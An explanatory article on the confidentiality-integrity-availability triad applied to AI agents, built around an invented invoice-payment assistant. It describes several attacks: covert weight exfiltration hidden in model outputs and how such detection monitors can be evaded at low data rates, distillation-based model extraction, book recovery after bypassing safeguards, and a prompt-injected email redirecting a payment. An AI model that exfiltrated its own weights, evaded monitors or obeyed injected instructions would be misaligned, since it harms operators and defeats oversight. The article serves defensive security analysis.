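# Confidentiality, integrity and availability in AI agents, and attacks that change what an agent is trying to do

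## What are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and what is an AI agent?

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three properties that computer security traditionally aims to protect. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those authorised to have it. Integrity means that nobody changes data, systems or behaviour without authority. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. Practitioners call these the CIA triad and classify security failures by which of the three properties was violated.

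An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out through a tool such as a mailbox or a database, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies now connect agents to email, files, source code and payment systems, so confidentiality, integrity and availability apply to them as they do to other software. But an agent's next action depends largely on the text its model has just read, some of which may come from strangers, whereas a conventional program mostly follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance.

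### The three properties

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Confidentiality covers personal privacy and trade secrets. Integrity includes authenticity (a message really comes from its apparent sender) and nonrepudiation (the sender cannot later deny having sent it), though some specialists prefer to count these as separate properties. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists several technical publications that take their definition of information security from the same law.

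*An Overview of Computer Security* (2004), a textbook chapter by Matt Bishop, gives an example of a breach of each property. In the confidentiality example, a university laboratory forbids students to copy each other's homework, but Anna leaves her files unprotected and Bill copies them. In the integrity example, an accountant who maintains a firm's books embezzles money by sending it overseas and hiding the transactions. In the availability example, merchants check a customer's balance with a bank's main server before they accept a cheque. The customer's accomplice cuts them off from that server, so they turn to a backup, which the customer already controls and which reports whatever balance suits her. The loss of availability matters here mostly because it leads the merchants to rely on false data, and breaches often combine like this.

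The properties also differ in how easy it is to detect a breach. Bishop treats confidentiality as a yes-or-no matter of whether the data got out. Integrity is harder to judge because it covers the trustworthiness of data as well as its correctness, and trustworthiness depends on where the data came from and how well people protected it on the way. If a newspaper prints a leak word for word but names the wrong source, the content is intact but the information about its origin is false. A deliberate attack on availability can be hard to recognize because it can look like unusually heavy use.

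### Where the triad came from

The study of confidentiality, integrity and availability grew out of the need to protect shared computers. An organisation with its own machine could protect it by isolating it physically, but that stopped working once many people used the same computer from distant terminals. Willis Ware's *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, a RAND Corporation paper presented in Atlantic City in April 1967, described such a system and how information could leak from it. Ware wrote that this was called the security problem in military terms and the privacy problem in civilian terms. The paper was concerned with confidentiality, and integrity and availability were added later.

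Later that year the Pentagon's research agency organised a task force chaired by Ware. Its 1970 report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, listed three possible aims for a deliberate intruder: to obtain information, to make the system operate to the intruder's advantage, or to make it unreliable or unusable for its legitimate operator. The second aim is broader than tampering with stored data, and arguably comes closer than many later definitions to what an attacker would want from an AI agent. Few people outside defence could read the report at the time, because the government kept it classified until 1975.

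In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James Anderson (1972) told the US Air Force that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment where violations happened by accident, and that their systems could not withstand a malicious user. He also thought the 1970 report had not had its intended impact and may even have done harm, because its criteria for secure hardware and software were necessary but not sufficient.

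The triad took recognisable shape in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sorted violations into the unauthorised release of information, its modification and the denial of its use, citing Anderson for the scheme. Its examples of denial include crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer. In 1980, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Security of Computer Applications* turned these violations into three objectives for federal agencies. Steven Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel, coined the abbreviation "CIA" around 1986.

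The Bureau classified events by their immediate effect on data because the eventual harms of computer failure, such as lost money, false arrest and loss of life, are too varied to compare. Two of its remarks are still relevant. It counted fictitious additions as violations of data integrity, so an invented invoice is a violation even if a clerk copies it into the books accurately. It also expected that as human review became harder, the most serious worry would often be whether the computer performed its critical functions correctly and without harmful side effects.

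### A breach needs a policy

All these definitions depend on the word "authorised" or a related word such as "improper", but none of them specifies who has authority over what. A security policy does that. Bishop defines it as a statement of what is, and what is not, allowed. A security mechanism is the method, tool or procedure that enforces the policy. No mechanism stopped Bill from copying, but he still committed a breach because Anna's carelessness did not give him permission. The same copying would not have been a breach in a laboratory that let students share their files.

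Bishop also gives a more formal version, which Chalmers' lecture notes *Security Policies* (2010) reproduce. The policy divides the system's possible states into a set *A* of authorised states and a set *U* of unauthorised ones. A breach occurs when the system enters a state in *U*. A secure system starts in *A* and cannot leave it. This condition can be written as *R* ⊆ *A*, where *R* is the set of all states the system can ever reach, including its starting state.

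The condition is a demanding one, because it covers every path the system might take. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative kind of requirement, and a hard one to prove, since a proof would have to show that somebody had anticipated every possible threat. Testing does not get around this. Anderson discussed the "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems in order to expose their weaknesses. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but a team that fails leaves the security of the system unknown. (No team he knew of had failed.)

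In practice, policies rarely divide the states so neatly, because people write most of them in ordinary language, which, as Bishop points out, leaves cases undecided. A student who looks through another student's directory but copies nothing may or may not have violated the homework rule, depending on local custom, rules and law. In *Security Policies*, Ross Anderson, Stajano and Lee describe a policy as a high-level specification of the security properties a system should have, and survey models in which "security" means very different things. Under the U.S. Code, an event counts as an incident if it jeopardises one of the three properties without lawful authority, or if it violates a security policy or an acceptable-use policy.

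Someone doing legitimate work can also exceed their authority. Saltzer and Schroeder defined "unauthorised" as contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information, and thought the biggest complication in a shared system was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user. Bishop's accountant is such a user. Bishop argues that authentication and access controls will generally stop an outside burglar, but that stopping the accountant takes very different controls because the accountant's access is genuine. An AI agent with a working login to the accounts is in much the same position, whatever the reason for its behaviour.

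### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue a text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model's context is everything it takes as input when producing its next output. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change between calls, so anything specific to the current task has to be in the context.

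*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a hybrid system that combines AI models with traditional software. On its own, the model only produces text, and the software lets that text have effects. The paper divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information (a search, a file read), and execution tools, which change something (writing a file, sending an email, running a command). The agent's memory stores knowledge and records of earlier actions, in some agents across many sessions. Its environment is the websites, file systems or applications in which it works.

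Their example is an agent that has to update a file. The model first works out the steps, then calls a tool to read the file, generates the new content and calls another tool to write it. In a simple agent, one model both plans and acts, while larger systems may use separate models for these roles or have several specialised agents work together.

The program around the model assembles the context, starting with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It then adds the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any notes from memory. As the work goes on, it adds the documents that the agent retrieves and the results of its tool calls. The model receives all of this as one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but how much weight the model gives to a part depends on its training. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text that the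 model treats as an instruction.

The parties behind these texts do not all have the same authority over the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity that holds authorisations in a computer system, and so the unit of accountability. For AI agents, the word also means a party whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow, such as its developer, operator or user. The writer of a web page that the agent opens is not a principal, even if the page contains commands.

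### An assistant that prepares payments

An invented example will make these parts concrete. A furniture maker uses an AI assistant to help with its bills. The assistant reads the firm's email, looks up suppliers and prepares payments. It has three principals:

- The developer is the software company that built the assistant and wrote its system prompt.
- The operator is the furniture maker, whose finance manager sets the payment rules.
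- The user is the accounts clerk, who gives the assistant its daily requests and releases the payments.

Suppliers can write to the firm, and the assistant has to read what they write, but they are not principals because they have no authority to direct its work. The same is true of anyone else who knows the firm's email address.

| Resource | What it contains | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
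| Accounts mailbox | Invoices, letters from suppliers, contract terms, staff expense claims | Read messages and send replies |
| Supplier register | Contacts, agreed prices, bank details | Look up entries, but not change them |
| Payment system | Past payments and drafts awaiting release | Read records and prepare drafts, but not release money |
| Memory | The assistant's notes from earlier sessions | Read and write |

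Under the firm's policy, correspondence and bank details may go only to the firm's staff and to the supplier they concern. Each payment must match a genuine invoice and go to the account in the register. Only the finance manager may change that account, and only after telephoning the supplier. The clerk needs the week's drafts in time for Friday's payment run.

Suppose on Thursday morning the clerk asks the assistant to prepare payments for all invoices due this week. The first turn of the loop goes as follows.

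1. The program builds the context out of the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the notes from memory and the clerk's request.
2. The model continues this text. Its output is a tool call, a short structured passage that names the mailbox search and gives the search terms.
3. The program recognises the call, checks that the assistant has permission to use that tool, and runs the search under the assistant's own login.
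4. The program adds the emails it has found to the context and runs the model again.

The next turn starts from this longer context. One email contains an invoice for £4,180 from a timber merchant, and the model calls the supplier register. The register returns the merchant's bank details, the program adds them to the context, and the model then calls the payment tool with the amount and the account number. The loop repeats for the other invoices. When the model produces a message with no tool call, the program shows the message to the clerk and stops. The clerk checks the drafts and releases them.

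The model chose the sequence of search, look-up and draft step by step from the context, rather than following one a programmer had written, and different emails would have led to different steps. Kim and colleagues treat this freedom to choose steps as one of seven dimensions on which an agent can be more or less flexible. The others are the trustworthiness of its inputs, the sensitivity of the data it can reach, the actions open to it, its memory, its range of tools and its user interface. The invoice assistant is at the flexible end of four, because it reads email from anyone, chooses its own steps, can change things as well as look them up, and keeps notes between sessions. It falls around the middle on tools and data, because its tools are a fixed set and its sensitive data is in known places. The clerk deals with it through plain text, the simplest kind of interface.

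Kim and colleagues see a general trade-off between flexibility and security, since each added freedom gives an attacker more places to start an attack. The firm could limit the agent's freedom by removing its memory or having a programmer fix the order of its steps. A fixed order would suit routine invoices, but it would probably work badly when a supplier puts two orders on one bill or sends a correction the next day. Messages like these are a large part of why a firm would want a language model to read its invoices.

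## What does each property protect in an AI system?

Confidentiality, integrity and availability apply to each part of an AI system separately, because copying the model, altering its notes and running up its bill do different kinds of harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes an attack in terms of a valuable asset, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. The assets in the paper include the model's weights, its data, the computers it runs on and the functions it performs. An agent also has a memory, logins for its tools and the power to change records in other systems.

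Eight assets cover most of what an attacker could want from an agent:

| Asset | Breach of confidentiality | Breach of integrity | Breach of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief runs the model without the owner | Someone adds a backdoor or degrades the model | The model cannot run |
| Training data | Private or licensed text leaks | Planted examples shape what the model learns | The developer cannot retrain or audit the model |
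| System prompt | A rival learns the developer's rules and methods | Changed rules affect every task | The agent runs without its standing limits |
| Context | Letters, prices and requests leak together | False or hostile text steers the next action | Filler crowds out the material the task needs |
| Memory | Notes on earlier sessions leak | A false note affects later tasks | The agent loses what it had learned about the job |
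| Tool credentials | A thief acts under the agent's name | Someone widens the agent's permissions | The agent cannot use its tools |
| Records the agent can change | An outsider reads drafts or files | An amount or account number is wrong | Staff cannot find or use the records |
| Computing budget | Usage patterns reveal what the firm is doing | Someone raises the spending limit | The agent stops before it finishes |

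The context brings together information that a firm normally keeps separate. At the furniture maker, one sequence of text may hold a timber merchant's bank details, a letter from a competing merchant and a note about a staff expense claim. A leak of the context would therefore expose information from several files at once.

Credentials are tiny compared with the other assets, and a thief who has them no longer needs the agent. With the login for the accounts mailbox, an outsider could read invoices and answer suppliers directly. The assistant could do the firm the most immediate damage through the records, since a wrong account number in a draft becomes a wrong payment if the clerk releases it. The cell with the least evidence behind it is probably the confidentiality of the computing budget. Kim and colleagues think that the timing of tool calls or patterns in network traffic could leak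 information, but they knew of no study of such attacks on agents.

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that the market already takes care of availability, because providers lose revenue and customers when their services go down. They see growing attention to confidentiality and too little to integrity. Their claim about availability seems right for a provider's servers but is less convincing for a customer's computing budget. An attacker can run up the customer's bill while the service stays online, and the provider may even earn money from the extra use.

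### NIST's four attacker goals

The asset table is organised by what can go wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI, instead start from what the attacker wants. They give four goals for attacks on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker tries to deny other users or processes "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality".
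- In an integrity violation, the attacker tries to make the system "misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that aligns with the attacker's objective".
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker seeks "unauthorized access to restricted or proprietary information that is part of a GenAI system".
- In misuse enablement, the attacker tries to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use".

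Privacy here is about as broad as confidentiality, since it covers the model's weights and architecture as well as personal data. Misuse enablement has no obvious counterpart in the triad. The attacker is often the user, who wants the system to produce something its owner has forbidden.

Whether a manipulated agent has lost integrity depends on how integrity is defined. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification of the weights, training data and infrastructure. Suppose an email leads the invoice assistant to draft a payment to a stranger's account. Nobody has modified any of those parts, so the system is arguably still intact by that definition. Under NIST's definition, it has suffered an integrity violation because it has misperformed against its "intended objectives" and served the attacker's. NIST's definition therefore includes the system's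 purpose in what integrity protects, but leaves open who decides what the intended objectives are.

Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four attacker goals in the index to their taxonomy. They list the indirect form, where the injected text arrives in material that the system reads, under every goal except misuse. An investigator who knows only that an attack used prompt injection therefore can't tell which property the attacker was targeting, because the same method can be used to steal information, commit fraud or stop the service.

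### Attacks on the model itself

Many attacks do not change what the system is trying to do. For example, a thief can copy a model while the original keeps answering its users correctly.

**Weight theft.** Suppose an attacker has broken into the server that runs a model. The weights of a large model are so big that sending them out in one go would be conspicuous, so the attacker hides pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the attacker controls. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how many days this would take:

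*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression. *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

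Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters (2.88 × 10¹³ bits), at most 200,000 accounts, hidden data making up at most a tenth of the output, and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. If the service sends each user ten pages of text a day, an attacker at those upper limits would need 6,000 days to steal the uncompressed weights and would have about a 1 in 400 chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance to 83%. If each user also receives one image a day, the time falls from about 118 days to under four.

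These times come from a model of theft, and nobody has observed a theft like this, but Brown and colleagues did measure the compression. They shrank Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens to repair the damage. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. (They call this 16-fold compression, though from 16 bits it is nearer 14-fold.) At 0.58 bits, closer to the compression the time estimates assume, it scored 48.4%. A model with 7 billion parameters dropped further, from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits, but it had only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not fully test the largest model's abilities.

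The owner of a model can check for this kind of theft by replaying prompts on a trusted server with the same random seed and comparing the answers. Small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches, so Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up the evidence over many responses. In tests on four models, when the attacker did not know the seed, the method raised the alarm on every simulated attack, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and never on the matching harmless traffic. An attacker who knew the seed could better avoid detection by sending less data per token. On one model, no such attack at the tested rates, up to 0.03 bits per token, set off the alarm within 250 responses. The researchers think rates this low could slow the theft of weights enough to matter, but would not stop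 the theft of small secrets, which include tool credentials.

**Model extraction.** An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by sending it a large number of prompts and training another model on the answers. Developers routinely use this training method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese laboratories, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

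Both figures come from the company whose models the operators were allegedly copying. They measure how much the operators queried the models, not how much ability the operators gained, and Brown and colleagues note that distilled copies typically perform much worse than the originals. Extraction is also hard to recognise from a single exchange. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. As with Bishop's homework rule, the copying is a breach because it violates a policy, in this case the provider's terms of use.

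*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) advises developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect extraction. The altered answers would be less useful for training, but honest customers whom the developer wrongly flagged would also get worse answers. The developer would therefore sacrifice some integrity to protect confidentiality.

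**Recovery of training data.** Models memorise parts of the text they learn from, and a person who supplies the beginning of a passage can sometimes get a model to produce the rest. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. After bypassing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from it, nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 yielded 76.8% and 70.3% without any need to bypass safeguards, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter and yielded 4.0%.

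Those are the most striking results. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an open model was known to have memorised heavily. Most attempts recovered 10% or less. The four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model that refuses to recite a book may still have memorised it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned three models (trained them further) to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, with no text from the books in the prompt. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to extract text from books by more than 30 other authors. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that this kind of attack is judged by whether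 it recovers text the model memorised in earlier training, rather than the text used for fine-tuning. The attacker modifies only their own version of the model, so other customers' models are unchanged.

A published novel isn't confidential, but the same kind of memorisation would threaten a firm that trained a model on its own correspondence. Experiments on famous books are weak evidence of how often a model memorises a letter it has seen once. An attacker may also be able to make leaks more likely by tampering with the training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews attacks in which poisoned training data makes a model leak other people's records, so a breach of integrity enables a breach of confidentiality.

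**Excess computation.** An attacker can exhaust a system by giving it work that looks legitimate but takes a lot of computation. Vassilev and colleagues list "increased computation" among the attacks on the availability of generative AI. Kim and colleagues write that an attacker may make an agent place costly calls to outside services, use up its memory or keep its loop running endlessly.

Long loops require a lot of computation because the model rereads the whole context at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens in total over ten turns and about 10 million over a hundred, which is about ninety times as much reading for ten times as many turns. Providers can reduce the computation by storing and reusing results for text the model has already read, but each extra turn still requires some.

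A supplier could do this to the invoice assistant by sending a bill with hundreds of attachments that keep referring to one another. The assistant would still be trying to prepare the right payment. The firm could cap the number of turns to limit the cost, but the attacker could still cause a delay. If the assistant reached its cap on Thursday night, the clerk would have no drafts for Friday's payment run.

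### What changes when the model becomes an agent

Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers on agent security and left out attacks on the model's internals, because putting a model in an agent does not fundamentally worsen them. What an agent adds is new routes to the model and new consequences when the model goes wrong. Kim and colleagues trace these to their seven dimensions of flexibility:

| Dimension | Least flexible | Most flexible | Main effect of more flexibility |
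|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No outside data | Any outside data | More ways in |
| Memory | None | Kept across sessions | More ways in |
| Tools | None | Any tool, including other companies' | More ways in |
| Workflow | Simple chat | Steps chosen by the model | More chances for the model to go wrong |
| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Any sensitive data | Worse consequences |
| Actions | Text replies only | Replies, look-ups and changes | Worse consequences |
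| User interface | Plain text | Interactive web pages | Worse consequences |

The resulting risks can be divided into seven categories. The first is untrusted interfaces, such as web pages, stored notes and third-party tools, which let hostile material in. The next three are failures by the model, which may follow the wrong instructions, pass data from an untrusted source into a sensitive action, or act on something it has made up. The last three are harms: a leak of private data (confidentiality), an unauthorised action or corrupted data (integrity), and a drain on resources (availability). A single failure by the model can lead to any of these harms. For example, an agent that follows a stranger's instruction might leak a file, corrupt it or waste a day's computing budget, depending on the instruction and the agent's tools.

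The furniture maker could have built its assistant up in stages. As a plain chatbot with no access to the firm's data, it could do little more than give the clerk bad advice. Once it can read the mailbox, anyone with the firm's address can send text to the model, but the worst direct result is a false summary. If it can also send replies, it could leak a contract. Letting it prepare drafts puts the firm's payments at risk. Finally, if the model chooses its own steps, there is no fixed limit on how long the loop runs or how much it costs.

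A firm can therefore look for permissions that add a lot of harm and little usefulness. If suppliers seldom need an automatic reply, the firm could remove the assistant's permission to send email, and the assistant could still prepare every payment. The table does not show how much risk each change would remove, because Kim and colleagues' mapping is qualitative. The dimensions also overlap. Removing the assistant's payment tool, for example, would reduce its tools, its actions and its access to sensitive data.

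Some attacks harm an agent's work without changing its objective. Kim and colleagues also describe attackers who supply harmful data without any instructions, such as false values for a financial calculation. In another of their cases, attackers find out which software package names models tend to invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. A coding agent that installs one is still trying to finish its user's program. Similarly, a convincing forged invoice could lead the assistant to prepare a payment the firm doesn't owe while it is still trying to pay genuine bills. Better checks on the data would help in such cases, whereas an agent that has taken on a stranger's objective may misuse accurate data.

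### Attacking an asset directly or through the agent

An attacker can compromise most of the assets in the first table by breaking into the place where the firm keeps them or by getting the agent to compromise them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who wanted the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models, which is the internal record of how a model works through a task. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption, compromising a database or getting into stored conversations.

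Attackers can also steal credentials this way. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026), a security vendor's summary of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a fraudster who used prompt injection against an AI company's automated testing environment to steal access keys for several providers.

A thief who wanted to redirect the furniture maker's £4,180 payment to the timber merchant could break into the supplier register and change the merchant's account number. That would take a stolen password or a software flaw, and the register's log might show a strange login. The thief could instead send an email that gets the assistant to put a different account number in the draft. This requires only the firm's email address, and the payment system records a permitted action by a permitted user, much as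 it would have for Bishop's embezzling accountant. But the thief gets paid only if the clerk approves the draft on Friday.

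## What is an agent's intent, and how can text change it while the code stays the same?

An agent's intent is the objective and limits that its authorised principals have set for it. Intent here means what people want from the agent, and doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. The furniture maker, for example, wants its assistant to do roughly this: prepare payments for genuine invoices, to the accounts in the supplier register, in time for Friday's payment run. If a thief's email gets the assistant to draft a payment to some other account, the assistant breaks that intent, even though nobody has changed its program or weights.

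It is less obvious whose wishes count when the principals disagree, and NIST's definition of an integrity violation doesn't specify. Two frameworks published in 2026 differ on this, mostly in how they treat the user, who is the clerk at the furniture maker.

### Intent as a standing profile

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a paper from Microsoft, derive an agent's intent from three sources that they treat as trusted:

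- **Organisational intent** covers the company's policies, legal obligations and security rules.
- **Role intent** covers the duties and limits of the job the agent does, including when it should hand a case to a person.
- **Developer intent** covers what the developer built into the agent through its system prompt, tools, information sources and expected workflows.

When these conflict, organisational intent overrides role intent, which overrides developer intent. A lower-ranking source can fill a gap that a higher one leaves, but it can't permit what the higher one forbids. If the developer's system prompt told the assistant to take bank details from the invoice, the firm's rule about using the register would still take precedence.

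The relevant rules may be scattered over policy documents and settings, so Copty and colleagues have a language model condense them into an Intent Profile with five parts. A profile for the invoice assistant might look like this:

| Part | What it records | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent's mission and what counts as success | Correct drafts for all genuine invoices due, ready for Friday |
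| Function | The tasks it may do | Read invoices, look up suppliers, prepare drafts, answer suppliers |
| Tools | Which tools it may use, and on what conditions | Use the payment tool only with the account number in the register |
| Data | Which information it may use, and for what | Send bank details only to staff and the supplier they concern |
| Boundaries | What it must refuse or pass on | Pass any request to change an account to the finance manager |

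The profile gives a standard for judging a run of the agent. Let *aₜ* be what the agent does at step *t*, *hₜ* the context at that step, and *P* the profile. The function *C*(*aₜ*, *hₜ*, *P*) equals 1 if the action is consistent with the profile in that context, and 0 if it isn't. For a run of *T* steps:

- The agent preserves its intent if *C*(*aₜ*, *hₜ*, *P*) = 1 for every *t* from 1 to *T*.
- Intent drift occurs if *C*(*aₜ*, *hₜ*, *P*) = 0 for at least one *t*.

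A single bad step therefore makes the whole run count as drift, even if the assistant prepares forty correct drafts and only one to a thief's account. A step can be an answer, a plan or a change to memory as well as a tool call.

This definition distinguishes an attempted attack from a successful one. If the assistant ignores a hostile email or reports it to the finance manager, the email is only an attempt to cause drift. The definition is also stricter than a permissions check. The assistant is allowed to send email, but it would go against its intent if it emailed one timber merchant's prices to a competitor.

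*C* is the hard part to work out. Copty and colleagues do not assume that anyone can determine it perfectly. They assume that the trusted sources are authentic, but not that they are complete, and the profile can't contain a limit that nobody wrote down or implied. A convincing forged invoice is also a difficult case. Paying it loses the firm money and breaks the rule that each payment must match a genuine invoice, but nothing in the assistant's context reveals the forgery, so it is debatable whether the action was inconsistent with the profile "in that context".

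### Is the user's request the standard?

This scheme does not treat the user's intent as a trusted source. Copty and colleagues use the profile to sort requests into four classes. A request with an explicit attack objective, such as getting round a security control, is malicious. Any other request is benign if it fits the profile. A request that doesn't fit is abusive if the user is deliberately trying to repurpose the agent, and out of scope if the user means no harm. For example, if the clerk asks the invoice assistant to plan a holiday, the request is out of scope, and an assistant that complies has drifted even though nobody attacked it.

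Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, start from the user's request instead. They extract an objective from it and then require four properties, which they illustrate with an assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients:

- **Task alignment** means that the objective is one the agent may pursue and that the run as a whole serves it. The cooking assistant breaks this if it starts shopping for a new pan because a recipe recommends one.
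- **Action alignment** means that each individual action serves the objective. Turning on the microphone to record conversation in the kitchen does not serve a request for recipes.
- **Source authorisation** means that the instructions the agent follows come from authenticated sources. A recipe website has no authority to choose which of the user's payment methods the assistant charges.
- **Data isolation** means that information goes only where permissions allow. The assistant breaks this if it mentions one user's grocery budget to another.

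Siu and colleagues do put some limits on the user. The objective has to fall within a set of allowed objectives, and they say the model's safety training typically determines what that set includes. They also count it as an attack if a user tells the agent to override its system instructions, for example to reveal a pricing method the developer wants to keep secret. But safety training, which excludes requests like help with a bioweapon, wouldn't normally exclude planning a holiday. If the system prompt doesn't mention holidays, the assistant can plan one for the clerk without breaking any of the four properties.

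The user's request can also be stricter than the agent's profile. Suppose the clerk asks for this week's payments and the assistant prepares next month's as well. Preparing payments is the assistant's job, so the extra drafts may well fit its profile, unless the profile limits it to what the user asks for. Under Siu and colleagues' framework, the extra drafts are a violation because they don't serve the clerk's objective. A firm that wants to catch both the holiday and the extra drafts needs to check the agent's actions against both the profile and the request.

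The thief's email exposes a more technical problem in Siu and colleagues' definition. They want to allow an agent to follow harmless instructions from outside, such as a recipe's oven temperature. Their formula therefore lets an instruction from an unauthenticated source pass if the resulting action serves the user's objective:

secure = task ∧ action ∧ (source ∨ action) ∧ isolation

Here "∧" means "and", "∨" means "or", and each word stands for passing the corresponding test. An action must pass the action test to be secure, and any action that does also passes the bracketed test, so the source test never causes a rejection. In their discussion, Siu and colleagues call the recipe website's choice of payment method a violation even though it serves the shopping objective, but their formula would accept it.

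The same gap matters for the £4,180 payment. A draft that pays the timber merchant's genuine invoice arguably serves the request to "prepare payments for all invoices due this week", even if the account number came from a stranger. The draft is wrong because it breaks the finance manager's rule that account numbers must come from the register. This is a good reason to include standing rules in the standard, as Copty and colleagues do. In their tests, monitors that had the profile were better at spotting completed attacks than monitors without it.

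Both frameworks need information that is hard to get. Applying source authorisation requires knowing which inputs caused the agent's action and where each came from. Siu and colleagues represent this knowledge with "oracles", ideal functions that real defences can only approximate. Their framework covers only confidentiality and integrity. They leave attacks that exhaust an agent's resources to ordinary system protections, so a firm would have to deal with availability separately.

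### Fixed weights and a changing context

Siu and colleagues describe each action of an agent with a short formula:

*aₜ* ~ *f*(· | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

The action *aₜ* is a random draw from the probabilities that the model *f* computes. The model computes them from the inputs to the right of the bar, which are the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr*ₜ₋₁ of earlier actions and their results, and the memory *M*ₜ, which includes the system prompt. The weights inside *f* stay fixed while the agent works, but the inputs change constantly, and anyone who can write some of them can change the probabilities. A stranger who emails the furniture maker can write part of *Tr*, because the record includes the results of mailbox searches.

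In two versions of Thursday morning, A and B, the clerk asks for the week's payments and the mailbox contains the timber merchant's invoice for £4,180. In version B, the mailbox also contains an email from a thief posing as the merchant, with a different account number and an instruction to use it.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Same | Same |
| Program, tools and permissions | Same | Same |
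| System prompt and notes in memory | Same | Same |
| Clerk's request | Same | Same |
| Merchant's entry in the register | Same | Same |
| Emails about the merchant | Invoice | Invoice and thief's email |
| Likely draft | £4,180 to the merchant | £4,180 to the thief, in some runs |

The thief's email leads to the wrong draft as follows:

1. The assistant searches the mailbox, and the program adds both emails to the context.
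2. The model turns every token in the context into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a standard model, a given token starts with the same vector whoever wrote it.
3. The model's layers combine these vectors. A mechanism called attention sets how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions, so the thief's sentences can affect what the model computes when it has to fill in the account number.
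4. The model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities.
5. The program draws tokens from these probabilities until the tool call is complete, then carries out the call.

Invented numbers show how sharply the outcome of step 4 can change. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible at the start of the account number, the first digit of the register's number and a different digit that starts the thief's number. If the register's digit leads by 5 points in version A, its probability is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁵), or about 99.3%. If the thief's email shifts the scores by 6 points in favor of the thief's digit, that digit leads by 1 point and has a probability of about 73%. Once the program picks the thief's digit, that digit becomes part of the context and makes the rest of the thief's number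 more likely.

Because the program draws the token at random, the same email can fail on Thursday and work the following week. Researchers therefore measure an attack by its success rate over many attempts, and a firm learns little from a single test in which the attack fails.

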